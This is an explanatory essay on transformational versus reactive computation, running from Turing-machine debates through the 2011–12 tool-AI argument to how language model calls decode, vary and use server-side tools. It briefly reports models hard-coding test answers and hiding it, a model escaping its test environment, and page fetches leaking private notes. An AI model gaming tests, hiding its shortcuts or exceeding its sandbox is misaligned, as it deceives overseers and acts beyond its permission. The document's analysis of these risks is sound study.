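In *Are there new models of computation*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) replied to a later paper in which Wegner and Eugene Eberbach counted interaction machines among several "superTuring" models and argued that Turing machines are too weak to describe the Internet, evolution or robots. To convince Cockshott and Michaelson, a new model should, for example, decide some problem that is undecidable for Turing machines, and it should be possible to build. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which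 is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program ever stops. A persistent Turing machine can be built about as well as an ordinary one can, but it doesn't meet the first requirement. Its answer to the first question about halting would come from a macrostep, which is an ordinary Turing machine computation, and Turing proved that no such computation can answer correctly in every case.

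The machine could give the right answers if its environment supplied them. The logician Martin Davis made this objection to "superTuring" models in general, arguing that uncomputable inputs may yield uncomputable outputs. Goldin and colleagues report the objection in the same chapter and reply that the power of interaction comes from observing and acting on the environment during the computation, whatever the quality of the prior inputs. This is a fair description of the car, but it explains how the car gets information, whereas Davis's point was that the information comes from outside. His point also applies to a later result by Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, that interaction machines can accept any language, meaning any set of strings. There are more such sets than finite programs, so for most of them something other than a finite program has to supply the answers.

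Goldin and Wegner also argue from the number of possible runs. All the finite inputs of a Turing machine can be put in a list, but the endless input sequences of an interactive system are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. However, the vending machine, with its one bit of memory, also has uncountably many runs, because its customers can press and pay in uncountably many orders. The number of runs measures the variety of the environment and is not evidence of what the machine can compute.

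Other critics object that the supposedly missing theory already exists. In his blog post *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson wrote that theoretical computer science has modelled interaction whenever it needed to since the beginning, and cited decades of work on interactive proofs and cryptographic protocols. *Practical intractability* (2012) distinguishes between expressing processes better than a Turing machine does and computing more than it does, and cites Turing's 1939 oracle machine, which can query an outside source and then continue with the answer. The oracle machine doesn't fit driving perfectly, because a textbook oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, while a road does so only if the query includes the time and everything the car has done so far.

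Researchers can propose new models of interaction without claiming that they are more powerful than ordinary functions. In another chapter of the 2006 volume, Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann study one component and one environment that exchange endless streams of signals. They hold that a theory of interaction has to go beyond the classical models, which deal with finite inputs. *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019) adopts the persistent machine and describes it as just a Turing machine that keeps information on its work tape between steps.

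Much of the dispute is therefore about what "compute" means. The critics are right if it means finding the values of functions. If it includes driving a car, then it includes something a machine can't do without taking input during its run, and nobody disputed that. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Feedback on Wegner Paper* find some fault with every one of Wegner's arguments but credit him with a good idea that deserves to be drawn out.

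The claim about specification doesn't depend on whether interaction adds computational power, which is disputed. The vending machine is about as weak as a computing device can be, yet its specification has to cover sequences of events. Lamport's leap from functional to reactive systems likewise concerns what one has to write down and prove.

### Specifications that no machine can meet

A reactive specification can also go wrong by requiring behaviour that no machine can guarantee, a failure the history function makes precise. Church's synthesis problem, posed by the logician Alonzo Church in 1957, asks whether one can automatically construct a circuit from a statement of how its outputs should relate to its inputs, or else determine that no such circuit exists. Pnueli and Roni Rosner took up the problem for temporal logic in 1989 and distinguished satisfiability from realizability. A specification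 is satisfiable if at least one behaviour meets it, and realizable if some machine meets it whatever the environment does.

Suppose a machine receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and must output a 0 or a 1 before the next input arrives. The specification requires each output to equal the next input. This is satisfiable, because every endless sequence of inputs has exactly one correct sequence of outputs, which is the inputs shifted one place to the left. If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, …, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0, ….

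But no machine can produce it. Suppose one could. Its first output depends only on the first input. If that output is 1, let the next input be 0, and if it is 0, let the next input be 1. Either way, the machine has failed. A faster processor or a larger memory would not help, and neither would the powers Wegner claimed for interaction, because the machine has to produce its output before the environment supplies the next input.

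The same task is trivial for a transformational program. Given the complete list 0, 1, 1, 0, it drops the first entry and returns 1, 1, 0. The relation between the two sequences is the same in both cases, and only the order of events differs. So even when a relation between whole sequences correctly defines what is wanted, and every input has a correct output, the system may be impossible to build.

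One can think of realizability as an endless game in which the environment chooses an input, then the machine chooses an output, and so on. The machine wins if the resulting behaviour meets the specification. A strategy for the machine gives an output for every history of inputs, so it is a history function, and the specification is realizable if some strategy always wins. Pnueli and Rosner gave a procedure that decides this for specifications in temporal logic and constructs a program when there is one. In the worst case, the procedure's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

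An assumption about the environment can make an impossible specification possible. If the inputs are certain to alternate between 0 and 1, the machine only has to output the opposite of what it has just received. Without such an assumption, the engineer has to change the specification. "Start braking one second before a pedestrian steps into the road" is satisfiable, but no car can guarantee it, because the car can't know in advance when a pedestrian will step out. The engineer could instead specify "Slow down whenever a pedestrian is close to the kerb", which depends only on what the camera has already recorded.

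## A route planner: whether tool AI is a transformational system

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for tool AI. The program takes a starting point, a destination and road data, and displays a route. A person does the driving and deals with any pedestrians.

### Reporting the action or executing it

The idea came up in an argument about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied how to keep an AI far more intelligent than people from doing catastrophic harm. Karnofsky was assessing the institute for GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, supported it. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records their discussion, which began by phone and continued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky asked why a very powerful AI would have to act at all. If a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, he argued, its programmers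 can have it report the results and do nothing else.

Karnofsky's first sketch of a tool AI was a two-line program. One line calculated a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other printed it. Two days later he gave Google Maps as an example. The user states a goal and gets back instructions with a map. If the user adds a constraint or corrects the destination, Google Maps only produces new instructions. It doesn't drive the car unless somebody connects it to the controls, which Karnofsky thought would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

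On 18 May he wrote the program out in pseudocode, which looks like this with shorter names:

```
utility = make_utility_function(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)      <-- an agent has execute(best_action) here
```

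The first line turns the request into a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how well it meets the request. The loop goes through the possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and keeps the best one so far. Suppose the ring road takes 31 minutes, the bridge 19 and the city centre 24, and the utility is minus the travel time. The scores are −31, −19 and −24, so the best action is the bridge. The last line displays that route, while the other version of the line makes the car set off for the bridge.

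A year later, Karnofsky (2012) described the same contrast in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent executes the action. IBM's quiz program Watson was an agent when it spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky believed that programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it in most or all modern software. He therefore expected very advanced AI to be a tool by default.

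He distinguished this kind of program from an agent locked in a box. The program contains no instruction to bring anything about in the world, so he said that describing it as "wanting" something was a category error. He also saw no reason to expect it to deceive the person reading its report.

### The case for the likeness

Karnofsky's pseudocode is very close to a transformational system. It ends by itself if the list of actions is finite and each prediction ends. An input/output relation can define a correct answer as any action that no other action on the list outscores (if two routes tie, both are correct). The program stores the best score and the best action only while it runs. It also runs at its own pace, since the user waits for the answer.

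A route planner has the advantage of showing its whole answer before anything happens on the road. A person can read the route, compare it with another program's, show it to a colleague or throw it away. In a self-driving car, by the time anyone examines the tenth steering signal, the first nine have already moved the car.

A program that has stopped also can't observe the effect of its answer and adjust, as the self-driving car could with its camera. Suppose a program's scoring somehow favoured talking the user into a certain route. If it kept running, it could try a friendly message, detect that the driver hesitated, and try a firmer one. If it had to finish before the driver reacted, it could succeed only by predicting the hesitation. Ending the run therefore makes it harder for the program to steer a person, though less so as prediction improves.

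Karnofsky's answers to two objections also fit this reading. The first objection was that a powerful program would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool takes its data as fixed and, if more would help, reports what to collect and why. The second was that an AI that improves its own code would inevitably become an agent. He replied that the improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Both times he replaced a seemingly continuous activity with a run that ends, after which a person decides what to do next. But he allowed the tool a few predetermined, safe actions for fetching data, and more freedom later in areas where human review had proved unnecessary.

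The planner differs most from a compiler in its specification. Everything a compiler's specification refers to exists when the run ends, but the planner's specification refers to the future. One can write down the relation "the best action according to the program's own predictions", but the user wants the action that really is best. This makes little difference for a route, because the user can drive it and time the trip. Karnofsky's example of a request to the more powerful program was how to become powerful, and nobody can check an answer to that quickly.

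### Bounded services and Scientist AI

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler took a related view, expecting advanced AI to consist of many services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, may need broad knowledge of the world, but its job ends when it delivers the translated text. Bounded time is a stricter requirement than termination, and the division program that ran for 32 years would not meet it.

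Drexler relied on more than time limits. Developers would train each service for a particular task, so nothing in its training would lead it to pursue wider aims after the task is done, and people would choose among the plans that services propose. Services could also develop new services, and even agents. If services keep commissioning work from one another, the collection as a whole is reactive, even though each job ends. Its safety then has to come from the narrow tasks and the human choices.

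The absence of goals matters even more in the "Scientist AI" that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio et al., 2025) proposes. The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper calls it non-agentic because its purpose is to explain the world, not to act in it or please people. The inference machine is stateless, so it formally counts as transformational, like a program that squares numbers. But a stateless program trained to win its users' approval could still flatter each of them in a single answer. Scientist AI's training is supposed to prevent this by aiming for accurate probabilities, whatever effect the answers have.

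Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design. It has been proposed as a guardrail for other AI systems, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and allow the action only if the estimate is below a threshold. This puts a transformational component inside a reactive system, where risk can build up over a run even if each action's risk is below the threshold. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

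### Tools that keep running

A text editor waits for a keystroke, changes the document and waits again. It has no final output, and the effect of each keystroke depends on everything typed before. It is clearly both reactive and a tool in the ordinary sense.

Route planners have also become reactive. Live navigation reads the car's position repeatedly during the drive and calculates a new route if the driver misses a turn. Its inputs depend on its earlier outputs, because the driver has been following them. It also has to announce each turn before the car reaches the junction, so the car's progress determines when it must respond. Its specification needs sentences such as "whenever the car has left the route, a new route appears within five seconds". But the program doesn't steer the car, so by Karnofsky's test it's as much a tool as a printed list of directions.

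The thermostat is a harder case because it acts. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes it as an automaton with two modes that switches the heating on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. Most people would still call it a tool, but it fails Karnofsky's test because it doesn't display a recommendation and wait for approval.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, gave a longer list of such software in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. A computer reallocates its memory without asking anyone, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky was disputing the claim that software normally works by making suggestions to people. He thought the small part of software that deals with people looks typical only because it's the part people see. The list is convincing on that point. It shows that programmers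 readily let programs act on their own when asking a person isn't worth the trouble, but it doesn't show that an AI has to act on its own.

Whether a program ends and whether it acts are thus separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

| | Reports to a person | Acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ends by itself | planner that displays one route | program that places one share order |
| Keeps running | live navigation | thermostat |

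The share order matters most for the comparison with tool AI. If the actions in Karnofsky's pseudocode are possible orders on a stock exchange, and "report" is replaced with "execute", the program compares the orders, sends the best one and stops by itself. It still keeps no state afterwards and runs at its own pace, and the same relation still defines which order is correct. Karnofsky would now call it an agent. A program can therefore change from a tool to an agent and remain just as transformational, so termination can't be what makes something a tool in his sense. An agent that executes an action like driving does have to be reactive, because driving a car requires taking in new information on the way.

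Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, sorts agents by how complex their interaction with the environment is. He calls the simplest kind "transformational agents", and they are transformational systems in Harel and Pnueli's sense. His examples are personal assistants, game players and programs that allocate resources in data centres. A streaming agent's output depends on the history of its inputs, as the vending machine's did. Embedded agents interact continuously with a physical environment, and cyber-physical agents also have exclusive control of physical objects, as a self-driving car does.

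The game player is transformational only if its job is to turn one position into one move. Over a whole game, the opponent's moves depend on the program's, and Sifakis himself describes planning as an alternation between actions the agent controls and actions it doesn't. As with Lamport's concurrent processes, the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

Other definitions of an agent exclude a program that runs once. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) collects several, including one by Franklin and Graesser, in which an autonomous agent acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses in the future. A single run lacks that feedback. Another definition in the paper distinguishes agents from subroutines by their persistence. *Autonomics* (2019), which Harel wrote with Assaf Marron and Sifakis, describes agents as proactive,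 with goals that may change over time. These definitions all differ from Karnofsky's test, which depends only on whether the program carries out the action itself. The statement "this AI is a tool and not an agent" can therefore be true of a program under one definition and false of the same program under another.

A user's request can also move a planner from one class to the other. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes transient goals, which an agent can set aside once achieved, from invariant goals, which it has to maintain. "Get me home" is a transient goal that one good route may achieve. "Keep my commute under half an hour" is invariant, so no single route achieves it, and either somebody has to run the planner every day or a program has to keep monitoring the traffic.

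### What a finished answer can still do

Having time to inspect an answer helps only if the person can tell whether it's a good one. Yudkowsky gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, where the true explanation for a recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a far more capable program recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people might not be able to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen adds Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of its plan may leave out a drawback that matters to people or present the plan in the best possible light. Users also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

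A prediction can cause what it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted program has to report whether a bank will fail this week. A prediction of failure would lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail, while a prediction of survival would lead them to leave it there, and the bank would survive. Either prediction would be correct, so a specification that asks only for correctness allows both. A program could therefore meet the specification perfectly and still ruin the bank, without having any wish to do so. Yudkowsky passed on a reader's version in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is near and certain, the patient commits suicide, and the program scores this as getting rid of the disease at no cost.

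Many correct answers can also add up to a bad result. Gwern mentions that people regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse through Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. In a small example, 3,000 drivers go from a suburb to a city every morning. They can take a narrow road and then a wide one, or a wide road and then a narrow one. A wide road always takes 40 minutes, and a narrow road takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 15 minutes on a narrow road and 40 on a wide one, for a total of 55 minutes.

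A route planner now finds a side street that joins the end of the first narrow road to the start of the other and takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to take it uses both narrow roads and arrives after about 30 minutes. A narrow road never takes more than 30 minutes, even with all 3,000 cars on it, so the planner recommends the side street to everybody who asks. Once they all follow the advice, the trip takes 30 + 30 = 60 minutes, five minutes longer than before. The advice is still right for each driver, because going back to either old route would take 70 minutes.

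Every run of this planner ends and gives the correct answer. The harm comes from feedback between runs. The answers change the traffic, and the traffic is part of the next run's data. The planner, the drivers and the roads make up a reactive system even if the planner stores nothing about its users.

A planner's answer may also be a program. Just as a compiler can produce an autopilot, a powerful planner asked for the best way to run a power grid could return the code of a controller that never stops. Tallinn raised a version of this in June 2011, when he wrote that even if the AI didn't rewrite itself, it might be enough for it to program another AI. Karnofsky answered that it could suggest such a program but not execute it. He was right about the planner, but the decision to run the code then rests entirely with the person who reads it, and it is difficult to read a large program well enough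 to be sure what it will do.

Tallinn's main worry was a change that would take even less code. Someone could connect a "master" program that keeps querying the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the program repeatedly queries which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Each run of the tool ends when it returns an answer, but the two programs together keep acting for as long as the loop runs. When Tallinn asked if adding such a loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely". He doubted that sending packets would give the system as much power as a well-funded person has. He also worried more about a person using the tool to take over the world than about such a loop.

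### Whether it would stay a tool

Tallinn thought Karnofsky's argument depended on too many things going right at once. The first very advanced AI would have to be of the Google Maps type, free of side effects, and never used to build an AI of another type. Tallinn gave this less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought it much more likely and attributed most of the disagreement to intuitions about how people would use such a program.

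Yudkowsky's reply was mainly about how the program works internally. The pseudocode goes through every possible action, which is infeasible for complicated problems. A plan with 20 steps and ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and scoring them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people needed 30 years and a lot of programming to find out how to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that does better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

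He was just as sceptical of the "report" line, which made the program a tool, because somebody has to define a good report. If a good report is one that makes the user's beliefs match reality, the program has to model the user and choose words for their effect on the user. If it's one that leads to an outcome the user will approve of, a false report may score higher than a true one. This is a serious problem for an AI that composes its own explanations, but it matters less for a program that only prints a route and a travel time.

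Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had dealt with such problems many times. Google Maps, for example, doesn't think as he does, but its display lets him use its results. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He added that even the algorithm that won a million-dollar prize for predicting Netflix ratings was a blend of 107 others, which makes it hard to see why it predicts what it does. In 2012, neither could point to an AI of the kind they had in mind to settle the matter. Yudkowsky concluded that building tool AI safely would take much the same skills as building a safe agent, but he didn't claim that tool AI was a bad idea.

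Gwern takes a tool AI to be a function from data to an output, and argues that such functions will lose out to agents even if they work as promised. Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the person who approves it. Making the program infinitely fast only doubles the speed. Once the program needs only a thousandth of a second, removing the person makes the process about a thousand times faster, so the faster the program gets, the larger the share of the time taken up by the person. The person may also stop contributing anything. In chess played by teams of people and computers, people at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the other side's computer could exploit.

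The rest of the argument is about intelligence. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it should do at least as well as a tool, and it does better whenever it can choose what to find out next. Suppose a bug was introduced in one of 1,000 successive versions of a program and remains in the last. A tester who picks each version based on the results so far needs ten tests to find the first faulty version, since each test halves the range. A tester who must choose all the versions in advance needs 999 tests to be sure of finding it. A transformational program with fixed data is in the same position as the second tester.

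Karnofsky has a good answer to this. The tool can recommend testing version 500 and stop, a person can run the test, and the next run of the tool can start from the result. Ten such rounds are enough to find the bug, so relying on a person only makes the search slower, which reduces the argument about intelligence to the one about economics. Gwern also uses "actions" to include choices that a program makes inside a single computation, such as which part of its input to concentrate on. A program can make those choices and still end with one output, so they don't count against transformational systems.

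The economic pressure is harder to answer. Karnofsky granted that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the world would then need security measures against such people. That may be correct, but it supports his criticism of the institute, not his expectation that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI.

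Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares could cite actual products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying hard to build agents because customers and investors want them. It also argues that engineers can't simply decide to make an obedient tool, because they train modern AI systems rather than write them line by line. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks, without being asked to, by writing code that returned the values the tests expected, and some users reported that it hid this. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its training rewarded cheating that went undetected.

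A program can cheat in this way without a loop. Suppose a squaring program is tested only on 2 and 3. Code that returns 4 for 2, 9 for 3 and 0 for everything else passes both tests, and a model can write it in a single run that ends. A person who reads those three lines will notice the special cases, but they're easier to miss in ten thousand lines, especially if the model has put them in a separate file. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. That case is different because the model had to act, get a result back and act again.

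Karnofsky's claim about tools depended on programmers being able to separate the calculation from what follows it. He allowed that some routes to advanced AI might rule this out, such as a black-box copy of a human mind. A trained model falls somewhere between such a copy and a program whose steps can be separated. Its developers can still decide whether the output goes to a screen or to the controls of a car. But no programmer wrote the calculation that produces the output, and nobody can check by reading it that the model scored its options by what the user asked for.

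## One call to a language model

Karnofsky's planner printed its best option and stopped. A single call to a language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, looks similar from outside. A program sends the model some text, gets more text back, and the call ends, much like a compiler run. Inside the call, however, the model produces its text in a loop, and some calls involve more than that loop.

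### From prompt to reply

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network takes the whole sequence and calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The standard name for this procedure is autoregressive decoding (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*).

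A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the choice of token depends on chance. If token i has the score yᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
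| Tuesday | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Friday | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting the software always picks the token with the highest score.

### How a call ends

The vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of a reply, and training makes this token likely where a reply would naturally end. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists several other ways a reply can end. The model may produce a phrase that the caller has chosen as a stop signal, output a request for the caller to run a tool, or fill the context window, which is the longest text it can process. A safety filter may block the reply. The reply may also reach the caller's token limit, which can be at most 128,000 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

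A limit on length guarantees that the loop ends, because the number of tokens still allowed falls by one with every pass and is therefore a variant in Floyd's sense. Without a limit, the run might never produce the end token. If the temperature is 0 and the software shows the network only the last N tokens, a run that never produces the end token must eventually repeat a sequence of N tokens, because there are finitely many such sequences, and from then on it cycles forever.

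The limit guarantees that the call will end, but the answer may be incomplete. If the division program from the first section were limited to two passes, it would divide 17 by 5 and return a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7. It would terminate, but its postcondition would be false. Anthropic's documentation includes a request to explain quantum physics with a limit of ten tokens, which cuts the explanation off after a few words. The limit can also cut off a tool request partway through, in which case Anthropic advises developers to repeat the call with a higher limit.

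The model runs at its own pace while the caller waits. Many services display the reply token by token, so a person can read and act on the first half before the model has generated the second. The call still isn't reactive, because the reader can cancel it but can't add anything to the text the model is working on.

### Why the same question gets different replies

At a temperature above 0, the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so two identical calls can give different replies. Even if every token in a 100-token reply had a probability of 90%, that exact reply would come up only about once in 38,000 calls.

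An input/output relation can allow for such variation. If the request is to name a prime number between 10 and 20, then 11, 13, 17 and 19 are all acceptable. But a program meets a specification only if every output it can give is acceptable, and the formula above gives every token a probability greater than 0. A call at T = 1 can therefore return any text in principle, including "15". Software can exclude the least likely tokens, but some wrong answers will usually remain possible. So developers measure how often the reply is acceptable, and the relation needs to include probabilities.

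Setting the temperature to 0 ought to remove the variation and make the call a function. On hosted services it often doesn't. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts a random number generator). Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs of the same test. These are results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

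| Questions | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Whether the variation matters depends on the specification. On the navigation questions, GPT-4o was nearly a function for a person who only wants the answer, but not for a program that expects exactly the same characters each time.

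The models in that test are old now, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the same effect in a newer one in September 2025. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

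The variation starts with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore slightly change a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and every later pass then starts from a different text.

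Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that replies vary because the hardware's parallel processors may finish in a different order each time. Its evidence is that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times gave identical results. Its own explanation fits a smaller test by Atil and colleagues, in which a Llama model run on their own machines, without the usual speed optimisations, always gave the same output. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of processors can also change the replies.

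Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also accepts a seed with each request, so even random choices come out the same when the caller repeats the call. On such a server, a call is a function of the text, the settings and the seed.

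Customers of a commercial service usually can't arrange this for themselves. Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic no longer lets callers change the temperature from its default, and returns an error if they try.

### What repeated decoding can compute

One pass of the network does a limited amount of arithmetic. The loop allows longer calculations because the network can read intermediate results from earlier passes. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that if the text can be any length, the loop can compute anything a computer can.

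The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple model of computation from 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. In this version, each step looks at the first two symbols of the string, finds the rule for that pair, appends the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. A few rules append two symbols, which lets the string grow. If every rule appended only one, the system would have only as much memory as its input takes up.

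Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. They found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at temperature 0, gave the right output for every rule. The rules cover every case that can arise, so the model can run the whole system, provided that it always gives the same output for the same pair of symbols.

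In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the list to 1,857 rules, only 14 of which append two symbols, and found a prompt that works for Meta's Llama 4. They also got the result from untrained networks with random weights by training only a codebook, which translates the symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols.

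The theorem describes a different procedure from the one that commercial services run. The Lag system works through its string from the front and may let it grow without limit, while a service stops at a maximum length. Each step of the simulation is also a separate, short call that takes the prompt and two symbols and returns one or two symbols and an end marker. The universal computer is an unlimited chain of such calls, plus something that stores the string and moves along it. Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided" because, unlike in an earlier proof, no outside program has to interpret its output. Removing that program is an improvement, but the universal computer is still much more than one call.

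Universality also does not show that a model is good at anything, since the untrained networks have it too. A network only has to look up 1,857 rules correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues accept this, and conclude that training makes a model easier to program with ordinary language but adds no computing power. They also argue that the failures other researchers have reported, in planning or mathematics for example, come from the prompts and not from inherent computational limits. That conclusion seems too strong for models in use. A user who makes one call with a length limit gets no benefit from a prompt that works on an unlimited string, and, as they acknowledge, some computations take too long to be practical. Every step of the simulation must also be right. A model that applied the rules correctly 99.99% of the time would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake in only 37% of runs.

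Without a length limit, nobody could always tell in advance whether a chain of calls that can run any program would end, because of the halting problem. The chain would still not be reactive, because its whole input is on the string at the start.

### When the server searches before it replies

Unlike the calls described so far, some requests in Anthropic's *Server tools* take in new text after the call has started. For example, a developer asks for information about recent breakthroughs in quantum computing and allows web search. The model's output contains a search query. Anthropic's server runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The model may then produce another query. When it produces an answer, the server sends it back, so the developer sends one request and receives one response.

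This loop also has a limit, by default ten rounds per request. If the server reaches it, the response comes back marked as paused, and the developer can send it back to continue. Every request therefore still ends, as long as each search ends. But an input/output relation between the request and the answer is no longer enough to define correctness, because the right answer also depends on what the search found. The second query may in turn depend on the first result, just as the self-driving car's camera images depended on how it had just steered. Replaying earlier search results would therefore work only if the model sent the same queries again.

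Information can also leave before the answer arrives. If the model puts a line from the user's private notes at the end of a web address and the server fetches that address, the website's owner can find the line in the site's log, whatever the final answer contains. In October 2026, Anthropic reduced the risk of such leaks by restricting the fetching tool in its managed agent service to addresses that had already appeared in the session, such as in a user's message or a search result. Karnofsky had allowed his tool AI a few safe actions for fetching data, but this example shows that even fetching a page needs some care.

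A tool call can end a request or fall in the middle of it, depending on who runs the tool. If the developer runs the tool, the response ends with the tool call, and the developer's program can refuse to carry it out. If Anthropic runs the tool, such as a search, the server carries out the call without returning to the developer first. When the model calls one tool of each kind at the same time, the server returns the response immediately and doesn't run the search until the developer's next request. The model therefore calls the search in one request, and the server runs it in the next.

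### Where the server keeps the conversation

While a call runs, its state is the text so far. The network's weights stay the same, and the next call has no information from the previous one unless someone supplies it. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, from 2025, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation every time. A developer can make up the model's earlier replies in that conversation, and the model will continue from them.

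In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a test version of "message threads", in which the server keeps the conversation and the caller sends only what is new. The same message, "And in winter?", can then get an answer about Oslo in one thread and about Nairobi in another. Time also matters, because a thread expires five minutes after its last request. But the model still works from the whole conversation, which the server assembles. Like the vending machine, the system can therefore be described either as taking the complete history as its input or as having a stored state.

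Files make a bigger difference, because two requests with identical text can lead to different results if their files differ. When the model runs code on Anthropic's server, the code works in a container, an isolated workspace whose files a later request can use if the caller sends the container's identifier. A program may have written a table there that appears nowhere in the conversation. A complete description of the input therefore has to include the files.

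Other stored data does not change the specification of the reply. For example, the server can cache its work on a long prompt to make later calls faster. Anthropic lets callers set the length limit to 0, in which case the request fills the cache and generates no reply.

### The boundary that makes a call transformational

A call to a language model is transformational if the system boundary encloses the decoding loop and all the model's input is fixed before it generates the first token. Stored messages and files count as input. A search during the run violates the second condition, even if the caller doesn't see it.

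| What is inside the boundary | When its input arrives | Ends by itself | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoding loop | all at the start | yes, at the length limit | transformational |
| A request with web search on the server | partly during the run | yes, at the limits on rounds and length | reactive while it runs |
| The server with all its users | as long as it operates | no | reactive |

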